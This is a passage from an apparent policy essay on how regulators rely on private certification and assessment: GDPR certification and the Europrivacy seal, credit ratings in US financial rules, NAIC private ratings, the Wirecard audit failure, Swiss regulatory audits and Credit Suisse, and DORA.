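The Court of Justice of the European Union said in its judgment that self-certification is not unlawful in itself, but that its reliability depends on effective ways to detect and punish violations. The Court did not have to decide whether Safe Harbor met that condition, and it did not examine the content of the Safe Harbor principles. TRUSTe's missed reviews and the false claims of membership therefore did not decide the case.

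The Court also objected to the narrow conditions under which national authorities could suspend transfers, because those conditions removed powers that the directive had given the authorities. This part of the judgment matters most for certification in general, because EU law on fundamental rights can prevent a certificate or self-declaration from blocking an independent authority's examination of a complaint.

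Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 October 2015, C-362/14, Schrems (Safe Harbor)* links the case to two later arrangements with the United States, the Privacy Shield and the Data Privacy Framework. Companies certify themselves under both. The Court struck down the Privacy Shield in 2020, again mainly because of surveillance.

### What a certificate counts for under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, deals with certification directly. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. When a hospital hires a payroll company, the hospital is the controller and the company is its processor.

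Three provisions let these organisations use an approved certificate as evidence:

- Under Article 24(3), the hospital may use one as "an element" in demonstrating that it meets a controller's obligations.
- Under Article 28(5), the payroll company may use one as an element in showing that it offers "sufficient guarantees", which the hospital must look for when it chooses a processor.
- Under Article 32(3), either may use one as an element in showing that its security measures suit the risk.

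The GDPR's phrase "an element" is deliberately modest and creates no presumption of conformity. Suppose the payroll company leaves a salary database open to the internet. Belgian cybersecurity inspectors would have a presumption to rebut, whereas the data protection authority can consider the certificate alongside access logs, contracts and staff testimony, and give it whatever weight it deserves.

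Under Article 42(4), certification does not reduce the responsibility of the controller or processor, or limit the tasks and powers of the authorities. They can still inspect a certified company, order it to stop using data, or fine it.

Articles 42 and 43 govern how a company gets a certificate. A scheme owner, often a private firm, writes the criteria. A national data protection authority approves them for use in its own country. For a seal that is valid throughout the EU, the approval comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit together. A certification body then needs accreditation from the data protection authority, the national accreditation body or both, for at most five years. It has to show that it is independent and has no conflict of interest. (An authority may also issue certificates itself.)

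The applicant must give the certifier access to its data processing and all the information needed for the assessment. The certifier must inform the authority before issuing a certificate, and the authority can order it not to issue one. The certifier must also give the authority its reasons for granting or withdrawing a certificate. Certificates last at most three years, and the holder can renew them. If the holder no longer meets the criteria, the certifier or the authority must withdraw the certificate.

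These rules give public authorities far more control than they had over privacy seals. The authorities decide on the criteria, can learn why a company passed, and can cancel its certificate. A certifier that neglects its own duties risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, whereas TRUSTe paid $200,000. But the company still usually chooses and pays its certifier, as PIP did, and the rules do not give the public access to the audit report.

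Transfers abroad are the one area where a certificate can do more than serve as evidence, because it can form part of the legal basis for sending the data. Article 46(2)(f) allows a company to send data to a country without adequate protection if the recipient holds an approved certificate and makes binding, enforceable commitments to protect the data. No authority has to approve the individual transfer, although an authority can still suspend the flow of data.

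### Europrivacy and the Board's 2026 opinions

The Board approved the first European Data Protection Seal, Europrivacy, in October 2022. The European Centre for Certification and Privacy wrote the criteria, and Luxembourg's data protection authority submitted them. The scheme is open to organisations in almost any sector, but each certificate covers only a defined set of data processing operations, which the scheme calls the "target of evaluation". If the payroll company has its salary system certified, its recruitment website may not have been examined.

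The auditor checks, among other things, that the company has a legal basis for each operation, responds properly to people who want to see or delete their data, and can report a data breach in time. Some criteria go beyond the law. For instance, every applicant must appoint a data protection officer, even if the GDPR does not require one. An applicant must also produce a report on the additional national rules that apply to it, because the GDPR allows such rules.

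The EDPB's *Opinion 14/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria*, adopted on 15 April 2026, approves revised criteria. Certifiers must finish any assessment under the old criteria by the end of 2026. Certificates issued under them remain valid for their full three years, so both versions will be in use until the end of 2029. A customer who sees the seal in 2028 will need to check which version it refers to.

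The revision also opens the scheme to companies outside Europe that are subject to the GDPR because they sell to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour. The conditions for these companies reflect Schrems I. Unless the EU has already recognised the protection in its country as adequate for the processing concerned, the applicant must provide a legal expert's report showing that local law and practice do not prevent it from complying. If it cannot show this, the certifier must stop the application before the audit begins.

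That is a sensible response to the flaw in Safe Harbor, but it leaves a difficult judgement to private parties. The Commission, with its own lawyers and direct access to the US government, twice approved arrangements that the Court then struck down because of American surveillance law. An expert and a certifier, both paid by the applicant, now have to make a similar judgement about other countries. They may do it well, and authorities can overrule them, but they have less expertise and more reason to reach the answer the applicant wants.

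A separate set of criteria, approved the same spring, covers recipients outside Europe that are not directly subject to the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 15/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026) accepts these criteria as a tool for data transfers. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen's commentary, *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance*, this is the first time the Board has approved a certification for that purpose. Article 46(2)(f) had therefore been in force for almost eight years before a company could rely on it by using a European seal.

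The EDPB's approval covers the criteria a company has to meet, but not the evaluation methods an auditor uses to check whether the company has met them. The EDPB may ask for general information about the methods, to judge whether the criteria can be audited, but states that this does not amount to approving the methods. At PIP, the approved design was sound but the checking was weak. In data protection, national authorities and accreditation bodies have to watch for this kind of failure, because the EDPB's opinion offers no assurance about the checking.

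### How many certificates exist

Schemes are easier to count than certificates. CNIL's *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), a map by the French data protection authority, shows a dozen schemes in January 2026 and one more in preparation. Two of these concern the skills of data protection officers and the quality of training providers, so around ten cover how companies handle data. The EDPB's *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, the Board's official register, listed at least four European seals by August 2026: the two from Europrivacy, one from the Dutch firm Brand Compliance and one from the German firm EuroPriSe.

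That register lists schemes and accreditation requirements but not the companies that have passed. Europrivacy certificates appear in a separate database, the *Registry of Certificates*, and become valid only once listed there. Users must enter at least three characters to search it, so the registry works well for checking a particular company's claim but does not display a complete list or a total. Neither register shows how many certificates are in force across Europe.

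Without the full list, a researcher cannot repeat Edelman's test and compare certified companies with others, for example by their rate of data breaches or upheld complaints. Edelman could do this because TRUSTe and BBBOnLine published their member lists. In this respect, outsiders could evaluate a private American seal in 2006 more easily than they can evaluate an official European one now.

### Certificates in investigations and fines

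Facebook's experience under Safe Harbor shows that the same certification can help a company with one authority and hurt it with another. It helped in Ireland, where the data protection commissioner refused to investigate Schrems's complaint because Facebook belonged to a scheme the European Commission had approved. Reopening the complaint took more than two years and a ruling from the EU's highest court.

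In the United States, a Safe Harbor certification could count against the company that held it. A company that publicly promised to follow the Safe Harbor principles and then broke them had deceived consumers, which gave the FTC grounds to act. The European Commission lists ten Safe Harbor cases that the FTC brought between 2009 and 2012, including those against Facebook, Google and Myspace. Orders in these cases forbade companies to misrepresent their privacy practices and could subject them to 20 years of independent audits. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle allegations that it had broken such an order. Most of the other seven cases involved companies that had let their certification lapse but continued to advertise it. The FTC could catch them just by comparing their websites with the official list.

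Under the GDPR, certification can count for or against a company. Article 83(2)(j) requires an authority to give "due regard" to approved certification when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. It sets no discount and does not require certification to count in the company's favour. An authority might be lenient with a payroll company that had a properly certified system and fell victim to an unusual attack. It might reasonably be harsher if the company had ignored the procedures described in its certificate, since the company could hardly claim not to know what was required.

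A company under investigation for a data breach will probably point to an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate rather than a GDPR certificate, because the ISO standard is much older and more widely used. TechGDPR's *GDPR certification*, a consultancy's guide, warns against confusing the two. No data protection authority has approved the ISO standard under Article 42, so Article 83(2)(j) does not apply to an ISO certificate.

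An authority can still take an ISO certificate into account under other factors in Article 83, such as the company's degree of responsibility given its security measures, or any other aggravating or mitigating circumstance. Under either factor, the evidence behind the certificate should matter more than the certificate itself. Records showing that the company tested its backups and closed old accounts could support a lower fine. But most ISO certificates don't cover whether the company had a legal basis for collecting the data, and security measures can't substitute for one.

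It is still unclear how much an approved GDPR certificate would reduce a fine in practice. The first schemes date from 2022, so authorities have had little time to investigate certified companies. The size of the reduction will also affect who applies. If authorities routinely gave certified companies a large reduction, certificates would be most valuable to companies that expected to be fined, a problem similar to the one Edelman found at TRUSTe.

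## Credit ratings written into financial rules

American financial regulators wrote rules that converted credit ratings, which are private companies' opinions, directly into capital requirements. In doing so, they gave up the freedom to decide how much weight a rating deserved, a freedom that data protection authorities have with GDPR certificates.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB and lower grades to D, for default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into steps called notches. Bonds rated BBB- or higher count as "investment grade" (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and the rest are "junk" bonds.

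### The 1975 net capital rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American brokers, has a net capital rule that requires a broker to hold enough easily sold assets to pay its customers if it fails. Because bond prices can drop, the broker subtracts a percentage of each bond's value, called a haircut, before counting the bond toward this requirement. In 1975 the SEC made the haircut smaller for bonds with high ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations".

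Suppose a broker owned corporate bonds worth $10 million. According to the SEC (2014), brokers calculating their capital had to deduct a haircut of between 2% and 9% from the value of bonds that two recognised agencies had placed in their top four categories, and 15% from most other bonds. At 9% the broker could count $9.1 million towards its capital, and at 15% only $8.5 million. The ratings therefore let the broker count an extra $600,000, even if it thought the agencies were wrong.

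The SEC's first draft did not mention ratings. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's archives, traces the idea of using them to firms close to the New York Stock Exchange, which already had a similar rule for its members. Some SEC staff objected and preferred to rely on market prices. They had recent reason to doubt ratings, because a division of Moody's had rated the railway company Penn Central "prime" until three weeks before its bankruptcy in 1970, although people in that division knew the company was in trouble.

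The SEC adopted the rule without saying which rating agencies it recognised or how others could qualify. A letter to Lehman Brothers in March 1976 later named Moody's, S&P and Fitch. By the time of the SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005), federal and state laws, foreign rules and private contracts also used recognised agencies' ratings, although the SEC had still not defined the term.

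### Partnoy's "regulatory licences"

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that credit ratings had become less informative since the mid-1970s, often changing only after bad news was public, while the rating agencies became more prosperous. He thought this contradicted the view of most scholars in the 1980s and 1990s that agencies depended on their reputations. On that view, if an agency's ratings were poor, investors would stop trusting them and borrowers would stop paying for them.

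He explained this with what he called "regulatory licenses". Once rules depend on ratings, an agency sells favourable legal treatment as well as information. The broker in the example wants highly rated bonds because it can hold less capital against them, so the company issuing the bonds needs a rating to sell to it. The company will pay for one even if neither side learns anything from it. The agency then loses less business through poor work than it otherwise would, and official recognition protects it from new competitors.

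Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, had made a similar complaint in 1995, when he told an SEC audience that regulators' use of ratings was causing a "chronic sickness" in his industry.

Highly rated bonds default less often, so Partnoy's critics are right that ratings contain some information. This doesn't refute him, because a rating can be informative and still sell for more than its information is worth. It is hard to say how much of the price comes from regulation, because an accurate rating is valuable both for its information and for meeting regulatory requirements.

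### Who pays, and who gets to choose

Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Between 1968 and 1970 they began to charge bond issuers instead, which gave them the same reason to be lenient as TRUSTe and PIP's notified body had. The economic historian Richard Sylla thinks critics are too cynical about the change. The new fees coincided with growth in the agencies' staff from a handful of analysts to 800 at S&P and 560 at Moody's by 1995.

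Issuers can also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a preliminary view and hiring the most favourable. This can inflate published ratings on average even if every agency is honest, because agencies make mistakes in both directions and the issuer publishes only the highest result. The SEC's requirement of two ratings helped somewhat, but an issuer could still leave out the strictest of the three large agencies.

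### The mortgage ratings of 2006 and 2007

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and divided these into slices. The lowest slices took the first losses, so rating agencies gave the top slices AAA ratings even when many of the borrowers were risky. Because the lower slices were harder to sell, banks bundled them again into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and the agencies rated much of the result AAA as well.

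*Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, states that Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations between 2000 and 2007. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest rating agencies doubled their yearly revenue to more than $6 billion between 2002 and 2007, mostly by rating complex products.

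Mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2006. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year, according to the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a Senate subcommittee report, describes how S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs on one day in January 2008. Some investors then had to sell because they could not keep bonds that had lost investment grade. Reliance on ratings, which had helped create demand for these securities, therefore made the collapse worse.

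Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, told the inquiry that in early 2007 Moody's had believed the securities had sufficient protection against losses. Agencies have also argued in court that ratings are opinions, which the First Amendment protects as free speech. That defence is more awkward for a rating agency than for a newspaper columnist, because ratings determined how much capital brokers had to hold.

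Many of the errors could have been honest mistakes. The agencies had little data on how the new, riskier mortgages would perform when house prices stopped rising. Their models also underestimated how many loans would fail together, which matters for CDOs because a bundle of slices is safe only if most of them do not fail at once. But an agency that lacks data can refuse to rate a product, and Senate investigators found that Moody's and S&P had failed to heed their own internal warnings about the mortgage market (Insurance Journal, 2011).

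Regulation can't be the whole explanation either. Foreign investors bought AAA mortgage securities because they seemed almost as safe as US government bonds and paid slightly more, and many of these buyers were presumably not subject to American rules.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress tried to end federal regulators' reliance on credit ratings in July 2010. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required every federal agency to replace references to ratings in its regulations with another standard of creditworthiness.

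The SEC's new version of the net capital rule, which took effect in July 2014, no longer formally relies on ratings. A broker may now use the small haircut if it decides, under its own written procedures, that a bond has only "a minimal amount of credit risk". Otherwise it normally takes the 15% haircut. One commenter objected that this created a conflict of interest, and that one broker might apply 9% to a bond for which another applied 15%. Ratings could still serve as de facto regulatory evidence, because the SEC let brokers consider outside assessments and said that ratings could be a benchmark for checking whether brokers had become too generous.

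The European Union was more cautious. Its Regulation 462/2013 required financial institutions to make their own credit assessments and not to rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. It also set 2020 as the target for deleting references to ratings in EU law that encouraged such reliance, but only if suitable alternatives existed.

The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank capital, kept ratings in its rules for countries that allow them. Under its 2017 standard, a bank using the simpler method needs at least €1.6 million of capital for a €100 million loan to a company rated AA-, and at least €8 million if the rating is BB. The bank must also do its own check of the borrower, which can raise the capital requirement but not lower it. The standard includes a separate method for countries that do not use ratings, such as the United States.

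Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, judged that the American reforms had failed and that reliance on ratings remained pervasive. He called this persistence "stickiness" and warned lawmakers in other fields to consider it before deferring to private bodies.

Ratings are hard to remove from financial rules partly because every substitute has a serious drawback. Partnoy favours credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand on a risky bond. Spreads react faster than ratings, but they can jump in a panic, and bonds that rarely trade have no reliable market price. A firm's own assessment is open to the SEC commenter's objection about conflicts of interest. Analysts employed by a public authority would avoid that conflict, but the authority would need to hire a great many of them.

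Section 939A also applied only to federal regulations. Ratings remained in private contracts and investment guidelines, which might still require a fund manager to sell a downgraded bond. State insurance regulators could keep using ratings too.

### Private ratings in US insurance

American states regulate insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). For most bonds, the NAIC automatically converts an agency's rating into an official designation, which determines how much capital the insurer needs. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), by the industry association SFA, reports that this happens for roughly 80% of insurers' fixed-income securities. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (2026), by NAIC staff Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, acknowledges that an agency needs only SEC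 recognition to take part, so regulators are relying on the agencies "with no oversight".

At the end of 2021 the NAIC replaced six broad risk categories with twenty narrower ones. AAA and A- bonds had previously had the same capital charge, so the change matched capital to risk more closely, provided the ratings were right. It also made a better rating more valuable to some insurers. Many turned to private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the party that pays. *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), reports that life insurers' holdings of bonds with these ratings grew about tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025.

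One paper examined about 57,000 securities that life insurers bought between 2020 and 2025. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same rating and similar features, roughly the usual difference between bonds rated A- and BBB-. Part of the extra interest compensated investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell. But privately rated bonds also defaulted more often, by 0.5 percentage points overall and 1.3 points among the better-rated half. The paper equates these gaps to ratings that are one and three notches too high, respectively. The default estimates are imprecise because they depend on only 64 defaults of privately rated bonds.

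Among bonds that paid similar interest, the difference in defaults almost disappeared. Buyers had apparently recognised the extra risk and demanded higher interest for it, while the capital rules still relied on the rating. This fits Partnoy's argument well, because the rating kept its regulatory value even though buyers did not trust it. It also suggests that charging investors instead of issuers for ratings would not always help, since these investors benefited from a lenient rating.

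Among large insurers, at least, those whose capital charges were due to rise most also shifted most toward private ratings. That effect had faded by 2025, possibly because insurers now have to send the NAIC a report giving the agency's reasons for each private rating. However, the NAIC (2025) complained that a "very large number" of private ratings had lacked the required report at the previous year-end.

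The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* describes a Columbia Business School study in which privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. The study estimated that life insurers would have to hold about $4.5 billion more capital if the ratings were accurate.

Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) reply that such a sum is only about 0.5% of the industry's capital. They work for KBRA, one of the three agencies that issue most of these ratings. They add that the study counts accounting losses instead of defaults, and that its best evidence concerns junk bonds, about a tenth of the privately rated total. The Chicago paper does use a measure of default, and it finds the larger gap among better-rated bonds. Both studies therefore find that private ratings are inflated, but they differ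 on which bonds are most affected. KBRA's point about size is fair for the industry as a whole, but less reassuring for some insurers tied to investment firms, where private ratings cover more than 20% of the rated portfolio.

The NAIC had itself found signs of the problem when it compared its staff's assessments of 109 securities with later private ratings, which were three notches higher on average. After the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew its report for further editing and has not published a new version.

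Since then, regulators have tried to recover some discretion. An NAIC committee voted in August 2024 to let its analysts challenge individual ratings, with a planned start in January 2026. After a delay, the power was in effect by August 2026, according to the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026). The regulators have also drafted a procedure for vetting the rating agencies and asked their staff to revise it with the accounting firm PwC.

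To overturn a rating, NAIC analysts must first agree that it looks unreasonable. They then request documents from the insurers that hold the bond, who have 45 days to respond and may get 45 more. If the analysts' own assessment differs from the rating by at least three notches, they can take the case to a group of state regulators, which hears the insurer and votes in private. The NAIC later publishes an anonymised summary. If the regulators reject the rating, the insurer can still use another agency's rating, if there is one.

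The three-notch threshold leaves considerable room for inflated ratings. An insurer needs about $1.5 million of capital for a $100 million bond rated BBB, and about $3.2 million if the rating is BB+, two notches lower. If NAIC analysts conclude that a BBB bond deserves BB+, they cannot ask for the rating's removal, and the insurer can keep holding less than half the capital they think the risk requires.

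## Financial supervisors that rely on private auditors: Wirecard and Switzerland

American insurance regulators use a fixed formula to convert private ratings into capital requirements. Financial supervisors also rely on company auditors, but usually without a formula. A stock market supervisor tends to assume that a listed company's audited accounts are sound unless something suggests otherwise, as German authorities did with Wirecard until 2020. Some banking supervisors, including Switzerland's, go further and have audit firms inspect banks for them.

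### From the first allegations to the missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a company based near Munich, processed card payments for shops and websites. In countries where it had no licence, it said partner companies handled the payments and shared the fees with it, an arrangement it called third-party acquiring. Much of its reported profit came from this business, and the cash supposedly sat in escrow accounts in Asia.

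The audit firm EY examined Wirecard's accounts each year. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body, then checked the published accounts of selected listed companies. BaFin, the state financial supervisor, normally became involved only after FREP had finished, but it could take over earlier if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work.

The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In 2015 and 2016 FREP examined the 2014 accounts, selected through its normal sampling and rotation, and found no error. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market supervisors, later reviewed how the German bodies had handled the case. Its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) criticises FREP for not looking harder at items that mattered to Wirecard's business, such as the money customers owed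 it, and for not being sceptical enough when whistleblowers and journalists made allegations during the examination. FREP did not examine the 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts in the following years, and BaFin did not ask it to.

Heise's *Wirecard scandal* reports that EY also had doubts, and wrote to Wirecard on 16 and 29 March 2017 that it had not seen enough proof of revenues from 2015 and 2016. EY threatened to restrict its audit opinion, but on 5 April it issued an unqualified one, approving the accounts without reservation, and investors saw only that opinion.

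Wirecard joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, in September 2018. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspected forgery of contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office. BaFin asked FREP to examine the accounts for the first half of 2018, but also banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Press reports in early 2019 also questioned whether the third-party business was as large as Wirecard said, but FREP and BaFin did not extend the examination to that business until October.

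Wirecard then hired another audit firm, KPMG, for a special investigation. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm much of the revenue from the partner companies. In June EY told BaFin that the bank confirmations for €1.9 billion in trust accounts were false, and BaFin notified the public prosecutor on 18 June. Wirecard announced on 22 June that the money was missing and filed for insolvency three days later.

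The private evidence that failed in this case was EY's unqualified audit opinions for 2014 to 2018. As at PIP, the decisive check was a fairly ordinary one, since an auditor can check a cash balance by asking the bank directly. The Financial Times reported shortly after the collapse that for three years EY had not done this with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money, and had relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee.

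The authorities can't blame EY for everything, because the allegations were public and officials had read at least some of them. But EY's audit opinions probably influenced how BaFin interpreted the press reports. An official who assumes that a company's accounts are sound is more likely to suspect its critics of manipulating the share price.

### What each body left to the others

Regulators often say that they rely on private checks because they have too few staff. That does not explain Wirecard. ESMA found that BaFin and FREP both had adequate resources and highly skilled people, and that both had assigned enough of them to the case. The weaknesses were mostly in how they divided the work:

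- BaFin left it largely to FREP to follow the press, and FREP did not pick up signals in the international media. BaFin's own accounting team was unaware of relevant articles, sometimes even when Wirecard's share price had dropped sharply after publication.
- BaFin needed substantial doubts to take over an examination, but FREP's reports to it were too vague to reveal whether there was reason for doubt.
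- Both bodies said they had no power to order a forensic investigation. The public prosecutor had that power but depended on them for a notification, and they believed that they needed strong evidence of a crime to send one.
- Confidentiality rules prevented the state watchdog for auditors from telling BaFin or FREP if it concluded that a company's auditor had broken the rules.

Together, these arrangements let everyone wait for someone else to produce the evidence, although each is defensible by itself. A prosecutor should not investigate on a rumour, for example, and an audit watchdog has reasons to keep its cases confidential.

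ESMA also raised concerns about BaFin's independence. Some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded securities related to Wirecard, and BaFin reported to the finance ministry so often, sometimes before acting, that the ministry could have influenced the case. ESMA saw no concrete evidence that the ministry had done so.

The reviewers tried to disregard hindsight, and they did not expect accounting supervisors to search for fraud where nothing pointed to it. They found both bodies' choice of accounts to examine in 2019 and 2020 fully satisfactory. Their lowest rating for either body was "partially" meeting expectations. BaFin received it for independence, and FREP for how it chose and examined accounts from 2015 to 2018, when a thorough examination might have stopped Wirecard before it joined the DAX.

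### Germany's reforms and the cases against EY

Germany abolished the private first stage. A law that took effect in July 2021 strengthened BaFin's powers to investigate accounts, and BaFin took over FREP's work at the start of 2022. The law also restricted share trading by BaFin's staff, required listed companies to change audit firms at least every ten years, and raised the limits on auditors' liability. BaFin still begins with audited accounts, since no supervisor could audit every listed company again, but it no longer has to wait for a private panel. According to btw.media, ESMA's *Follow-up Report to the fast-track peer review* (2024) found that the German framework was much improved but that only real cases could show whether the improvement would last.

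The audit watchdog, APAS, concluded in April 2023 that EY had breached its duties in the audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reports that APAS fined the firm €500,000. APAS also banned the firm for two years from taking on new audits of companies "of public interest", but let it renew existing contracts. Reuters' *EY fined, banned from some audits in Germany over Wirecard scandal* (2023) reports that APAS also sanctioned five individual auditors.

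Damages could cost EY far more, as Wirecard's insolvency administrator is seeking €1.5 billion. In December 2025, more than five years after Wirecard collapsed, the Federal Court of Justice largely granted his demand for EY's audit files, including internal working papers, although the claims for the 2014 and 2015 files came too late. The judgment, printed in WPK Magazin (2026), quotes an auditor who had investigated the case for a parliamentary inquiry. The auditor could not understand how EY had given the 2016 accounts an unqualified opinion, and spoke of "serious failures".

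Shareholders have had less success. Like the women with PIP implants, they turned to the private checker because the company that had deceived them had no money left. Thousands had hoped to settle the main questions in a single model case. Knauth's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) explains that the Federal Court of Justice ruled in October 2026 that claims against EY do not belong there, because the model procedure covers false information given to the capital market, and Wirecard's management published the accounts and EY's opinions. Shareholders can still sue EY individually for breaching its duties as an auditor, and *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that their lawyers want to resume the suspended suits. BaFin is better protected than EY. The same court rejected an investor's claim for damages against BaFin in January 2024.

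The criminal trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two co-defendants has been running since December 2022. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the planned date for the verdict. The parties agree that fraud worth billions took place but dispute who committed it.

### How Switzerland uses audit firms as inspectors

Swiss banks undergo two kinds of audit. The financial audit, like EY's audit of Wirecard, covers the accounts. The regulatory audit covers compliance with supervisory law, such as the rules on capital, risk management and money laundering. The bank chooses and pays the audit firm, so the firm has the same reason to please its client as a rating agency paid by a bond issuer. But the firm reports its findings to the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), which uses them to supervise the bank.

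FINMA's *Auditing of banks and securities firms* explains that auditors have to examine a field more often and more thoroughly when its net risk, the risk left after the bank's own controls, is high. A bank with many foreign clients and weak checks on where their money comes from, for example, would have a high net risk in that field. For the largest banks, FINMA sets the audit strategy in discussions with the audit firm. A small bank without heightened risks or significant weaknesses can ask for less frequent audits, every two or three years.

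The audit firm then sends FINMA a standardised report describing its procedures, any irregularities and its recommendations, along with a statement of its own independence. FINMA learns much more from this than BaFin could from an unqualified opinion on Wirecard's accounts. FINMA can also appoint a different audit firm or an independent expert as an "audit mandatary" to look into a particular matter.

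The International Monetary Fund (IMF) raised concerns about FINMA's dependence on audit firms in its 2014 and 2019 assessments of Swiss financial supervision. The IMF's *Switzerland* (2025) states that the system still "relies heavily on regulatory audits", and that these audits are no substitute for a supervisor's own on-site work. It strongly recommends giving FINMA the power to commission regulatory audits and decide what they cover.

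FINMA can answer that it does not depend on the auditors alone. Its own inspections of banks in 2025 produced more than 500 findings, according to FINMA's *Supervisory activity by sector*, and its staff returned where necessary to check whether the banks had fixed the problems. They also inspected companies that banks outsource work to, whose own audit reports the banks might otherwise have to trust. Audit firms can visit far more banks than FINMA's staff could, and FINMA already has a say in what the auditors examine at the largest banks.

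These are good arguments for using audit firms, but they do not explain why banks, rather than FINMA, should hire them. FINMA could instruct the same firms and people itself and recover the cost from the banks. It does not seem strongly opposed to change. In its *FSAP report 2025 by the International Monetary Fund*, FINMA welcomes the recommendation for greater legal powers in general, though that is not the same as endorsing every item.

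### Credit Suisse as a test of the Swiss system

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, lost about $5 billion in 2021 when the investment firm Archegos failed, and several other scandals damaged its reputation. Clients withdrew large sums from October 2022. In March 2023 the Swiss government arranged an emergency takeover by its rival UBS.

FINMA knew about many of the problems at Credit Suisse from its own work, so the crisis was not the clear failure of private evidence it would have been if regulatory auditors had kept assuring FINMA that the bank was well run. According to its review of the crisis, published in December 2023, FINMA carried out 108 on-site inspections at the bank between 2018 and 2022. These led to 382 demands for corrective action, and FINMA classified the risk as high or critical in 113 of them. It had also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the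 bank since 2012. More honest or more careful auditors could have added to these findings, but FINMA already had more than it managed to make the bank act on.

FINMA blames its limited powers. It could not fine banks, and Swiss law had no regime assigning responsibility to named senior managers. The IMF partly supports this, noting that FINMA can act against individuals but rarely does, because it needs a great deal of evidence to show that a particular person was responsible.

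That defence does not cover FINMA's decision in 2017 to grant Credit Suisse a "regulatory filter", which FINMA made without being misled by a private auditor. The filter softened the effect of a stricter method of valuing subsidiaries, so the parent bank could report more capital than it otherwise would have had. A parliamentary committee that investigated the crisis criticised this relief in December 2024. FINMA points out in its 2024 annual report that the committee also found that the filter was lawful and that the public had been able to learn of it.

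There is also some evidence of a private failure, but it concerns the financial audit. In March 2023 Credit Suisse's auditor, PwC, reported that the bank's internal controls over financial reporting were not effective. The bank conceded that they had also been ineffective at the end of 2021, a year for which PwC had approved them. PwC appears to have missed the problem in its 2021 audit, but this did not cause the run on the bank.

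Outsiders cannot judge the regulatory audits because the reports are not public. Comparing the reports with the findings of FINMA's inspectors would be the most useful test. The comparison would strongly support the IMF's position if it showed that the auditors had missed most of the 113 serious problems. If the auditors had reported those problems, paying them differently would have made little difference at Credit Suisse, and the evidence for reform would have to come from other banks.

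The main reforms proposed after the collapse therefore concern how FINMA can act on evidence. The parliamentary committee recommended letting FINMA fine banks, intervene earlier, hold senior managers responsible and speak more openly about its supervision. FINMA supports these changes, but they require new legislation. In September 2025, the IMF found that FINMA's powers were still limited compared with international standards.

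Changes to the audits have been smaller. *FINMA Circular 2025/1 Audit* (regalert.today, 2024) summarises new rules that forbid audit firms to sell certain kinds of regulatory advice to the banks they inspect. The rules also clarify how banks choose and replace audit firms, but each bank still chooses and pays the firm that inspects it. The Federal Audit Oversight Authority (FAOA), which supervises the audit firms, merged its financial and regulatory audit departments in January 2026. It had signed an agreement to share information with FINMA in December 2025 (FAOA, 2026). German confidentiality rules had hindered that kind of exchange in the Wirecard case.

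## DORA and the certificates of banks' technology suppliers

FINMA's staff inspect some of the companies that Swiss banks outsource work to. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation 2022/2554) leaves most of this checking to the banks. DORA, which has applied since 17 January 2025, sets common rules for how financial firms manage technology risk, report incidents, test their systems and deal with technology suppliers. Risk Ledger's *DORA third party suppliers guide* cites estimates that DORA covers more than 22,000 firms.

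Many of these firms buy from the same few suppliers. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, collects data on their outsourcing. According to Allen & Overy's *Outsourcing on the rise*, ten providers, most of them American, receive 30% of these banks' outsourcing budgets. The ECB reports that nearly all the banks run some critical functions in the cloud. About a fifth of the critical contracts cover work that the bank could not take back if something went wrong.

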